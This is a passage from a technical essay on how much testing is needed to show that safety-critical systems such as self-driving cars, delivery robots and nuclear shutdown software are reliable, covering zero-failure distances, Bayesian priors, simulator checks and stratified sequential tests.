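### The older impossibility arguments

Aircraft engineers faced the same minimum for failure-free testing decades earlier. Regulators commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and engineers wanted to use complex software in systems that had to meet this limit. Reaching the minimum by testing a single computer would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

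*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a Bayesian analysis to show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and then sees a program run for a time *t* without failing, should give it only even odds of running for another *t* without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can expect roughly another 1,000, but not a million. To be confident of a million hours after such a short test, the observer must have been almost as confident before it.

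Two years earlier, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion with conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They also considered redundancy as a solution. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But the versions may share mistakes because the same inputs are difficult for every team. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by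 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to a target rate of one failure per billion hours. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation, finding the last fault that must be fixed to reach that rate would take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

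These arguments apply only to a limited range of claims. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours. They accept that testers can measure rates above one in a million, and assume that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of the system. Neither paper shows that ultrareliable software is impossible to build. Littlewood and Strigini cite telephone exchanges whose service records eventually showed extremely high reliability, but the difficulty is knowing this before a system enters service.

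Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on a claim that the software will very rarely fail. At the time, British nuclear guidelines didn't let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate, redundant protection to achieve a lower failure rate.

Road deaths fall just outside Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. At 25 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, some 270 times the aircraft limit. Thousands of cars can also run the same software at once, so test miles accumulate quickly. But some developers aim for cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Showing a hundredfold improvement would take at least 27.5 billion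 miles without a death.

### From an acceptable risk to a driving distance

Carmakers use the same formula for less severe events. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without any breakdown, for example because a system misreads a situation. Its example is an automatic emergency brake that stops the car for an obstacle that isn't there, so that the car behind may run into it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review from the Technical University of Darmstadt, break the example into steps:

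1. The developers choose a benchmark. False braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers.
2. They use traffic statistics to divide the number of rear-end collisions by the total distance driven. This gives the acceptance criterion, which they can tighten with a safety factor.
3. They assume that false braking follows a Poisson distribution and calculate the distance the car must cover without any:

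distance = −ln(alpha) / acceptance criterion

If the acceptance criterion were one event per million kilometres, 95% confidence would require three million kilometres without false braking. The standard's example uses 67% confidence, which requires only 1.1 million, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three. At 99% confidence the distance is 4.6 million kilometres, about 4.2 times as far. (Betschinske and colleagues give the increase as 4.6 times, which would be right for a starting confidence of about 63%.)

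The same calculation for collisions gives larger numbers. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car-parts supplier Bosch uses a German average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches this average requires 11.6 million kilometres of driving without a collision.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the driving requirement. They found significant shortcomings in all of them and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

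Most false braking does no harm, and accounting for this can shorten the required test distance. If only one false stop in 20 would cause a collision, the car can brake falsely 20 times as often for the same risk, and the required distance falls by a factor of 20. The developers then need good evidence for that ratio, including how it varies with traffic and speed.

Testers can also count an earlier, more frequent event. An emergency braking system may wrongly predict many collisions without acting on them. Testers can measure how often it makes these false predictions and what fraction of them trigger the brakes, then multiply the two estimates. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the product has at most a 5% chance of being too low. But measuring the second quantity on the road also takes many miles. Recordings from older cars could supply the data if developers can show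 that the new system makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as on the road.

Sequential testing does well in the review because it is well understood and requires no knowledge of the system's internals. Its main benefit is that testers can continue after an event, whereas the zero-event plan would require them to change the system and start again. Betschinske and colleagues don't expect it to shorten the minimum distance, except that they calculate an SPRT at 99% confidence could pass a system sooner if its designers accepted a false rejection rate above about 92%. This exception comes from Wald's approximate limits. An SPRT that passed a system after an event-free record shorter than the minimum distance would have a false acceptance rate above 1%, whatever its nominal rate.

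One published SPRT appears to need less driving because it compares an acceptable system with a worse one. Passing that test shows only that the results fit the acceptable failure rate better than the worse one, so a system slightly below the required standard could pass easily.

The remaining approaches use prior knowledge, simulation, unusually difficult routes or statistical models of near misses.

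### What Waymo's miles can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's public safety data, its cars crashed less often on those miles than human drivers do in the same areas, with 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

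The table shows how far Waymo's cars would have had to drive to pass two tests against those human rates. The SPRT compares the human rate with half that rate, and its distances are averages for cars that crash at Waymo's observed rates. For deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately, the table uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Minimum distance with a clean record | Average distance for the SPRT |
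|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million miles | 2.1 million miles |
| Airbag opens | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million | 4.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | not reported | 275 million | unknown; at least 540 million |

Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the first three outcomes. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. The likelihood ratio favouring half the human rate over the full human rate is in the hundreds of billions. Waymo updates its figures regularly and uses ordinary confidence intervals, which don't account for repeated analysis of the data, but this hardly matters with such a large ratio.

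The human benchmark is a greater source of uncertainty. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and it combines the records of many software versions.

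The data don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million calculated by Kalra and Paddock, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages.

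The fleet is covering these distances much faster than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary 100 cars. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 540 million miles in late 2027 and 1.6 billion around the start of 2033. Reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

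Even so, Waymo's record does not refute Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that developers can't demonstrate a low death rate by test driving before releasing a car. Waymo collected these miles after removing the human driver, and it uses a separate safety review to decide whether each software version is ready for release.

### Can near misses stand in for crashes?

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they could shorten a test considerably if they reliably predicted crashes. Burton suggests using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. For the delivery robot, testers could record the smallest gap between the robot and each pedestrian it passes. They would then fit a curve to the smallest of these gaps and extend it to zero to estimate the chance of a collision.

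Extrapolating from near misses to collisions works only if collisions are extreme versions of the near misses. If a robot always sees pedestrians but sometimes brakes late, it will leave a range of gaps, and the smallest ones will provide some information about its collisions. But if it occasionally fails to detect a person in a grey coat, it may leave generous gaps until it hits one. Littlewood and Strigini warned about this problem in software generally, where failures tend to come from specific combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Betschinske and colleagues accordingly rate the threat to the validity of extreme value methods as anything from minor to severe, depending on how testers apply them.

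Developers have also counted disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests but unsuitable as the basis for a safety claim. The number could fall because the software has improved, but also because the routes are easier or the drivers trust the car more.

Even real crashes can be a poor guide to more serious ones. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. If that ratio had held for Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, about ten would have been that severe, but only about three were. Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash better than others. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The human ratio would have overstated the danger of Waymo's cars, and it would understate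 the danger of a car that avoided minor bumps but sometimes failed to see a lorry.

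## Can prior evidence or simulation shorten the test?

The delivery robot's developers already know something about it before a test starts, perhaps from the record of an earlier model, an emergency stop that engineers have verified, or a million simulated trips. None of this shortens an SPRT, a group-sequential design or a betting test, which still need at least about 3/p trips to pass a robot. A Bayesian test can finish sooner because it offers a different guarantee, that the robot is probably good enough given the prior and the results.

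### Updating a belief about the failure rate

For the rate of a rare failure, the usual prior is the Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. The update is simple addition. After k failures in n trips:

new a = a + k, and new b = b + n

With a = 1 and b = 0, all failure rates are equally likely. Larger whole-number values work like an imaginary record of b trips with a − 1 failures.

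Suppose the operator will release the robot when there is a 95% probability that it hits a pedestrian on fewer than one trip in 100,000. The developers judge that an earlier model's record is worth 400,000 trips with one collision, so a = 2 and b = 400,000. With x = b/100,000 = 4, the probability that the rate is below the limit is:

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x) ≈ 91%

About 74,000 trips without a collision would raise this probability to 95%. If the robot instead hits someone on trip 50,000, then a = 3 and b = 450,000, and the probability drops to 83%. Raising it to 95% would then take about 180,000 more trips without a collision.

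Without the earlier model's record, the robot would have needed 300,000 collision-free trips. But a robot exactly at the limit has a 48% chance of completing 74,000 trips without a collision, so the shorter test offers little protection if the earlier model is a poor guide to the new one.

### How long should the next test be after a failure?

The regulator of a nuclear plant faced this question in the 1990s. The plant's owner had offered to test the reactor's shutdown software in 5,000 simulated emergencies, with no failures allowed, to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the software failed, engineers would have to repair it and test it again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test.

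This sounds cautious because it gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, proposed two rules that keep the whole record. For software that runs continuously, with time measured in hours, their main example works like this:

- **Rate rule:** test until there is a 99% probability that the software fails less than once per 1,000 hours.
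- **Prediction rule:** test until there is a 99% probability that the software will run for the next 46.5 hours without failing.

Both start from the belief that all failure rates are equally likely. The probability of no failure in the next t hours is (b/(b + t))^a, and Littlewood and Wright chose 46.5 hours so that both rules initially require 4,605 hours without a failure. After one failure, the requirements differ:

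| First failure after | Further clean hours, rate rule | Further clean hours, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5,638 | 8,234 |
| 2,033 hours | 4,605 | 7,201 |
| 4,000 hours | 2,638 | 5,234 |
| 4,605 hours | 2,033 | 4,628 |

After a late failure, the rate rule makes the next test shorter than the original, whereas the prediction rule always makes the next test longer.

The prediction rule is more conservative because it depends on how high the failure rate might be, while the rate rule depends only on the probability that it exceeds the limit. Software that passes the rate rule after one failure has the same 99% probability of meeting the limit as software that passes without one, but its expected failure rate is 39% higher. The chance of running the next 46.5 hours without a failure depends mostly on that expected rate, and bringing it back down after the first failure requires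 roughly doubling the total test time.

The rate rule also has the usual weakness of repeated looks at the data, which is that the chance of wrongly passing the software grows with each test. Suppose the software fails exactly once per 1,000 hours on average and the repairs make no difference. It has a 1% chance of passing the first test under either rule. Under the rate rule, its chance of passing by the fourth test is about 2.4% and still growing. Under the prediction rule, its chance of ever passing is only about 1.05%, because each failure adds about 4,600 hours to the requirement and the software fails four or five times in that period.

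Littlewood and Wright recommend the prediction rule for safety-critical software, but they acknowledge that neither rule accounts for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

### Using only the beliefs that someone can defend

A Gamma distribution assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few engineers can justify that much detail. But they might be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that these cars cause at most one-hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers". They could base that claim on a simple safety system, separate from the trained software and verified by conventional methods.

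Fitting a convenient curve to that statement can be dangerous. A Gamma distribution with a = 1 fits it exactly, but it also puts the chance that the cars are worse than human drivers at one in 10^100. A team that used this curve could claim with near certainty, before driving a mile, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. The engineers didn't say how bad the cars might be in the other 10% of cases, so that part comes only from the choice of curve, and a short test without any deaths can't correct it.

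Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that fits the stated beliefs and using the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to tests in which failures occur and applied it to self-driving cars. In the paper's example, a company wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

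If nobody dies during the test, the worst prior has only two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the cars are exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, and a 10% chance that they are a hair worse. Cars that are barely worse are the hardest bad cars to detect. The odds in favour of the cars start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the required distance is:

ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10^−8 − 1.09 × 10^−10) ≈ 69 million miles

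The conventional calculation requires 275 million miles. If the engineers were initially only 10% sure, the odds would start at 9 to 1 against, and the required distance would be 476 million miles.

Driving the 69 million miles without a death only halves the doubt, from 10% to 5%, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing the same. Most of the confidence comes from the engineers' initial estimate of 90%, so a regulator should examine the evidence for that estimate at least as closely as the driving record.

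A death during the test makes the method much stricter. To claim at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a company would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if it started by treating all rates as equally likely. The worst prior is now one in which the good cars are almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10^15 miles. A death is nearly impossible at that rate, so seeing one is strong evidence that the cars are not good. Raising the minimum to one in 10^12 would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, although no fleet test could show which minimum was right.

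The worst prior also depends on which quantity assessors are estimating, so they can't reuse one pessimistic prior for every quantity. In a 2020 extension of this work, Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the probability of meeting a limit can give too optimistic an estimate of the average failure rate, and vice versa.

### Is another test worth its cost?

The rules so far determine when the evidence is strong enough for release. A manufacturer also has to decide whether to keep looking for that evidence, since testing can hurt people and may end in failure anyway. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, treat this as a sequence of quarterly decisions with three parts:

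- **State:** the numbers of tests and incidents so far, which determine the Gamma belief.
- **Action:** how many tests to run in the next quarter.
- **Reward:** a bonus if the belief reaches the release threshold, minus a penalty for each incident during testing.

A computer works backwards from the last quarter. For every possible record, it finds the number of tests that gives the highest expected reward, including the value of the records those tests could produce.

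A collision makes further testing of the delivery robot harder to justify. Before the collision, the robot needs 74,000 clean trips. Its chance of completing them is (400,000/474,000)^2, or 71%, and the expected number of collisions is 0.37. A single batch of that length is worthwhile if the release bonus is more than about half the penalty for a collision. After the collision on trip 50,000, the robot needs 180,000 clean trips. Its chance of completing them is 37%, with 1.2 expected collisions, so a single batch is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than three times the penalty.

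If the record is already worse than the limit, one last large batch of tests is rarely justified. Morton and colleagues calculate that, with a 95% release threshold, the bonus for release would have to be at least 1,800 times the penalty for an incident. This is probably too high, because their formula for future incidents treats each test as having its own failure rate. Suppose a system has had two incidents in one test and the limit is one per test. If all tests share one unknown rate, as in Littlewood and Wright's formula, four more tests would produce eight incidents on average, with a 4% chance of none. A ratio of 200 would then be enough. That still supports their advice against running the batch, since few manufacturers would consider a release worth 200 serious accidents.

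If a manufacturer's incident record is above the limit but several quarters remain, continuing to test in small steps can be worthwhile. The case for continuing is stronger if the manufacturer has run few tests, so the bad record may be bad luck, or if it expects to improve the system or has good outside evidence that the system is safer than it looks. A large bonus, plenty of remaining time and a willingness to wait for the reward also strengthen the case. In Morton and colleagues' main example, continuing above the limit was never best without expected improvement or outside evidence. Manufacturers should test most heavily when they have seen few incidents but haven't yet run enough tests to prove the system safe.

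These policies serve the manufacturer's interests more than the public's. The bonus is the same whether a system barely passes or is nearly perfect, and the model includes no penalty for accidents after release. The model also treats tests as free.

*Experimental Design for Operational Utility* (2023), an article on defence testing, accounts for the cost of tests and treats better systems as more valuable. In its example, a weapon-like system that either hits or misses is tested at most 100 times. After each test, the testers accept the system, reject it or continue, whichever has the highest expected value. When the cost of all 100 tests rose from 2% to 20% of the value of a perfect system, the range of results that justified continuing shrank considerably.

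With an all-or-nothing requirement, that range shrank only a little. Because barely passing was worth much more than barely failing, testers had a reason to continue even when they had only a small chance of getting dozens of hits in a row. A regulator that uses a sharp threshold may therefore encourage long tests of systems that will probably fail.

### How far can testers trust a simulator?

Simulation can provide the outside evidence in such a model, but it doesn't always shorten the test. Morton and colleagues compared prior evidence that pointed to different incident rates. Evidence for a rate of half the limit reduced the real testing required if the testers trusted it. Evidence for a rate of 90% of the limit reduced testing only if they trusted it very strongly. With moderate trust, it increased testing, because the true rate could easily be above the limit. Evidence for a rate at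 the limit increased testing at every level of trust.

To decide how much to trust a simulator, testers need to separate two kinds of error. Sampling noise is the difference between the failure rate in a limited number of simulated runs and the rate that an unlimited number would give. Simulator bias is the difference between that unlimited-run rate and the system's failure rate in the real world. Running more simulations reduces the noise but not the bias.

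In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a check called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimate of the failure rate is probably close to the estimate from real tests. In their example, the two estimates must be within 2 percentage points of each other with 95% probability.

A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%), a gap of 1.15 percentage points. The variance of each rate is approximately rate × (1 − rate) / runs, and adding the two variances gives the gap a standard error of 0.88 points. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the true gap is within 2 points is about 83%, which is too low for the simulator to pass the check.

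The team then doubles the number of simulated runs to 4,000 and sees 102 near misses. The probability rises to 91%, but mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have been only 84%, and even an unlimited number of runs would have raised it to just 85%. Most of the noise comes from the 500 road scenarios, and more simulation can't reduce that noise.

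The team then improves the simulator, and the new version just passes, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%). Over 50,000 runs, its near-miss rate is 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval describes only the simulator. The road data alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%.

Repeatedly adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 17 near misses is also similar to unplanned optional stopping, because the simulator may reproduce chance features of that sample. Zhao and colleagues warn that passing the check doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate. They recommend combining the check with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development, and repeating it as real data accumulate.

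Checking a simulator against real trips is almost useless for rare failures. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian once in 100,000 trips, 500 real trips will almost certainly include no collisions, so a simulator in which collisions are impossible would match the real collision count exactly.

### Correcting the bias with paired runs

Two failure rates can also match when the failures happen in completely different places. A stronger check is to run the same scenarios in both worlds and compare the results one by one. The differences can then correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

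estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) on the paired runs

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips on the pavement and the team repeats each one in a simulator. Five trips fail on the pavement and six in the simulator, so the simulator's failure rate is 1 percentage point too high. In another 2,000 simulated trips, 7% fail. Subtracting the 1 point gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

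How much this helps depends on whether the same trips fail in simulation and in reality. If four of the failures occur in both, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 140 real trips. If none do, it is only as precise as one from about 42 real trips, and the team would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

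For this policy, each comparison used 60 objects, with five real and 100 simulated attempts per object. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding up to 700 more simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval. For a general-purpose policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over 20% fewer.

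For the general-purpose policy, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. Because the correlation can depend this much on the test conditions, a team should measure it before running thousands of simulations.

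These savings were calculated from completed trials, as were most of the savings for sequential comparisons of policies. The guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional scenarios come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues didn't have models of thousands of matching real objects, so they took the additional models from an existing library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. Although paired trials can correct the simulator's errors about an object such as a cup, they can't correct for a library that overrepresents cups.

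Pairing doesn't remove the 3/p floor for rare failures either. To show that a simulator misses fewer than one real collision in 100,000 trips, the team would need about 300,000 paired trips without a missed collision. By then it would have enough real trips to test the robot without the simulator.

### Moving from cheap tests to realistic ones

Many teams run several kinds of test between a simple simulation and the street. A delivery robot might start in a crude simulator, then move to a detailed one, a fenced course, and finally real pavements. Multi-fidelity testing combines the results of such tests, which differ in cost and realism.

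Paired corrections can link these levels. Suppose the robot fails on 7% of trips in the crude simulator. On a smaller set of matched trips, its failure rate is 1 percentage point lower in the detailed simulator than in the crude one. On a still smaller matched set, its failure rate is half a point higher on the pavement than in the detailed simulator. The estimated failure rate on the pavement is then 7 − 1 + 0.5 = 6.5%. The team can make thousands of crude runs and use the detailed simulator and the pavement only to measure the corrections. But each correction has its own sampling noise, so an extra level helps only if its results agree closely with those of the levels next to it.

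Defence programmes often lack the data for such a calculation. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) explains that different organisations run the contractor, developmental and operational tests, which differ in their aims and realism. The developers' data are often proprietary, while the military may have sensitive data that it can't share with them.

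Seif and colleagues use the example of software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. The levels include blurred and original video, and drones with worse and better cameras. They recommend that developers share summaries when they can't share raw data. In the example, a map of the software's errors showed that most missed or wrong detections were near the edges of the picture. They also want programmes to document how realistic each level is and measure how its results relate to those from the other levels. They call for computational methods to combine the evidence but don't propose a stopping rule.

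The cost-benefit approach in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility* suggests a rule for when to stop simulating, because "accept" can mean moving on to the next phase of testing. A team would keep running cheap tests only while the results might change its decision to pay for more expensive ones. For example, if a crude simulator is reliable about how wheels meet kerbs, and a robot tips over at every wet kerb in its first 50 simulated runs, the team can send it back for repair without booking a fenced course for physical tests.

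## Does passing on average cover every part of the domain?

A delivery robot can meet its limit on average and still fail on most trips in one kind of weather, because a rare condition has little effect on the average. Testers can see how little by dividing the domain into strata, such as icy pavements or night trips in rain, and writing the failure probability as a weighted sum, as Zhao and colleagues do for self-driving cars:

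θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + …

Each w is a stratum's share of trips in the operational profile, and each numbered θ is the failure probability within that stratum.

Suppose 2% of the robot's trips are icy. It fails on 80% of those and on 4% of the rest:

θ = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.04 ≈ 5.5%

This robot would pass the SPRT about 90% of the time. The test would take about 180 trips on average, and only three or four of them would be icy. Now suppose a hard winter raises the icy share to 10%:

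θ = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 11.6%

The same robot now exceeds the operator's 10% limit. If the testers had drawn their trips from the hard winter, the robot would have passed only about 1% of the time.

Dividing the town into more strata doesn't lengthen a test of the average, and neither does adding more scenarios. But the test result holds only for the weights used in that average. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

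### How much change can a result survive?

If the testers know the failure rate in each stratum, they can recalculate the average for any new weights. If a fraction w of trips are icy, the robot's average failure rate is 0.04 + 0.76w, which reaches 10% when 7.9% of trips are icy.

Usually they know only a bound on the average. Suppose a share d of all trips moves from some conditions to others. At worst, the robot never failed on the trips that disappear and always fails on the ones that replace them, so:

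new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

Statisticians call d the total variation distance between the two profiles. In the hard winter it is 8 percentage points, so a 5.5% failure rate could rise to at most 13.5%. To be sure of staying under 10% after any change of that size, the testers would have to show a failure rate below 2% beforehand, which takes 149 clean trips instead of 29.

This bound is useless for rare failures. If the limit is one collision per 100,000 trips, moving 1% of trips could in principle add 1,000 collisions per 100,000. A bound based on ratios works better. If no condition becomes more than c times as common, no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of c, so:

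new failure rate ≤ c × old failure rate

With c = 1.5, a collision rate of one per 100,000 can rise to at most 1.5 per 100,000. There is no such bound if the new profile includes a condition absent from the old one. Both bounds also assume that the failure rate within each stratum stays the same, and thicker ice could change that rate.

A team that knows both profiles in advance can test for both with one set of trips. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that the team should sample each condition in proportion to the larger of its shares in the two profiles. For the robot, those larger shares are 10% for ice and 98% for everything else, so about 9.3% of test trips should be icy. The team then reweights the results for each profile. In the ordinary profile, for example, an icy failure counts as 0.22 of a failure and any other failure as 1.08. The largest weight in either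 profile is 1 + d, or 1.08, and no other sampling plan can lower that maximum.

### What does a claim about every part cost?

If the operator wants the robot's failure rate to be below 10% of trips in each of 100 strata, the test requires 29 failure-free trips per stratum, or 2,900 in total. The team also has to seek out icy conditions, because it would need 1,450 random trips on average to collect 29 icy ones.

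If the operator accepts the robot only when every stratum passes, each of the 100 tests can keep its ordinary 5% error rate, without the usual correction for multiple tests. Berger (1980) proves this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using the example of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for qualities such as strength and colourfastness. A robot that should be rejected fails on 10% of trips or more in at least one stratum. To be accepted, it must pass the test for that stratum, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Having to pass the other 99 tests can only lower its chance of being accepted. The bad robot most likely to be accepted is therefore one that fails on exactly 10% of trips in a single stratum and almost never fails in the others.

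Each entry on a published list of strata that passed is a separate chance to be wrong. If the robot failed on exactly 10% of trips in all 100 strata, about five would appear on the list by luck, and the chance of at least one false entry would be 99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the Bonferroni correction limits each stratum's error rate to 0.05%. That requires 73 trips without a failure in each stratum, or 7,300 in total.

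Requiring every stratum to pass protects the public cheaply, but it is very hard on good robots. A robot that fails on 1% of trips everywhere has a 75% chance of completing 29 clean trips in any one stratum. Its chance of doing so in all 100 is:

0.99^2,900 ≈ 2 in 10 trillion

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that when every test must pass, false rejections need a correction for multiple testing but false acceptances do not. For the robot with a 1% failure rate to have a 90% chance of passing overall, it must pass the test in each stratum about 99.9% of the time. A fixed-sample plan that achieves this allows five failures in 103 trips per stratum, for a total of 10,300 trips across 100 strata.

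### Stopping early within each stratum

Sequential tests save more than half of those trips. The testers can run a separate betting test in each stratum against a 10% failure rate, using the bet suited to a robot that fails on 1% of trips. For such a robot, the capital reaches 20 after about 43 trips on average, so all 100 strata take about 4,300 trips. With no deadline, the robot will eventually pass in every stratum. For a published list, the capital in each stratum would have to reach 2,000, which takes about 107 trips per stratum on average.

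A bad stratum can end the whole test quickly. Suppose the testers also bet against the claim that the robot fails on 5% of trips or fewer, and reject the robot if the capital from this bet reaches 1,000 in any stratum. Summed over 100 strata, the chance of wrongly rejecting a robot that meets the 5% limit in every stratum is at most 10%. The robot that fails on 80% of icy trips would be rejected after about 13 trips on ice, so it makes sense to start with the strata that the engineers trust least. The testers may also use earlier results to choose the next stratum. Hait proves that this preserves the guarantee within each stratum if they choose before seeing the next result.

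A fleet operator might instead want an alarm when the robot starts failing in any part of the domain. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) develops tests for this purpose. They monitor many streams of results at once and are designed to stop quickly if any stream is bad.

### Where should the trips go?

Strata can make the estimate more precise even when only the average matters. Random draws leave the share of icy trips to chance. If the testers fix that share at 2%, they remove this source of noise, and 235 trips give as precise an estimate of the robot's average as 300 random ones.

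They can do slightly better by sampling the more variable strata more heavily. Neyman allocation, from 1934, makes each stratum's number of trips proportional to:

w × √(θ(1 − θ))

The square root measures how much the results vary within the stratum. It is 0.40 on ice and about 0.20 elsewhere, so Neyman allocation doubles the icy share to 4%. The testers then have to count each icy result at half weight. Neyman allocation needs 230 trips, only slightly fewer than the 235 needed with proportional sampling.

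The best allocation depends on what the team wants to claim:

| Aim | Icy share of test trips |
|---|---|
| Match the operational profile | 2% |
| Estimate the average as precisely as possible | 4% |
| Bound the average by adding up a separate interval for each stratum | 11% |
| Make the same zero-failure claim about ice and about everything else | 50% |

The 11% comes from a rule that Hait derives for teams that need a valid interval for every stratum at all times, perhaps because they may change the weights later. Under this rule, each stratum's share is proportional to the Neyman quantity raised to the power 2/3.

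Those separate intervals require more trials because adding them up allows for all the strata being at their worst limits together, which is unlikely. Hait calculates that, with J equally common and equally variable strata, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as one from a single test of the average, so it takes at least J times as many trials to reach the same width. In simulated comparisons of two systems over four strata, a single test of the average typically needed 965 trials, while the best design with separate intervals needed 4,520.

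*Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) offers a compromise for teams that sample by stratum but need only the average. Many combinations of stratum failure rates would put the robot's average at exactly 10%. It might fail on 10% of trips everywhere, or on every icy trip and 8.2% of the others. For each combination, the testers run a betting game in every stratum and multiply the capitals together. They accept the robot once they have ruled out every combination. This method pools evidence across strata, so the evidence doesn't have to be sufficient in each stratum separately.

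### How finely should testers divide the domain?

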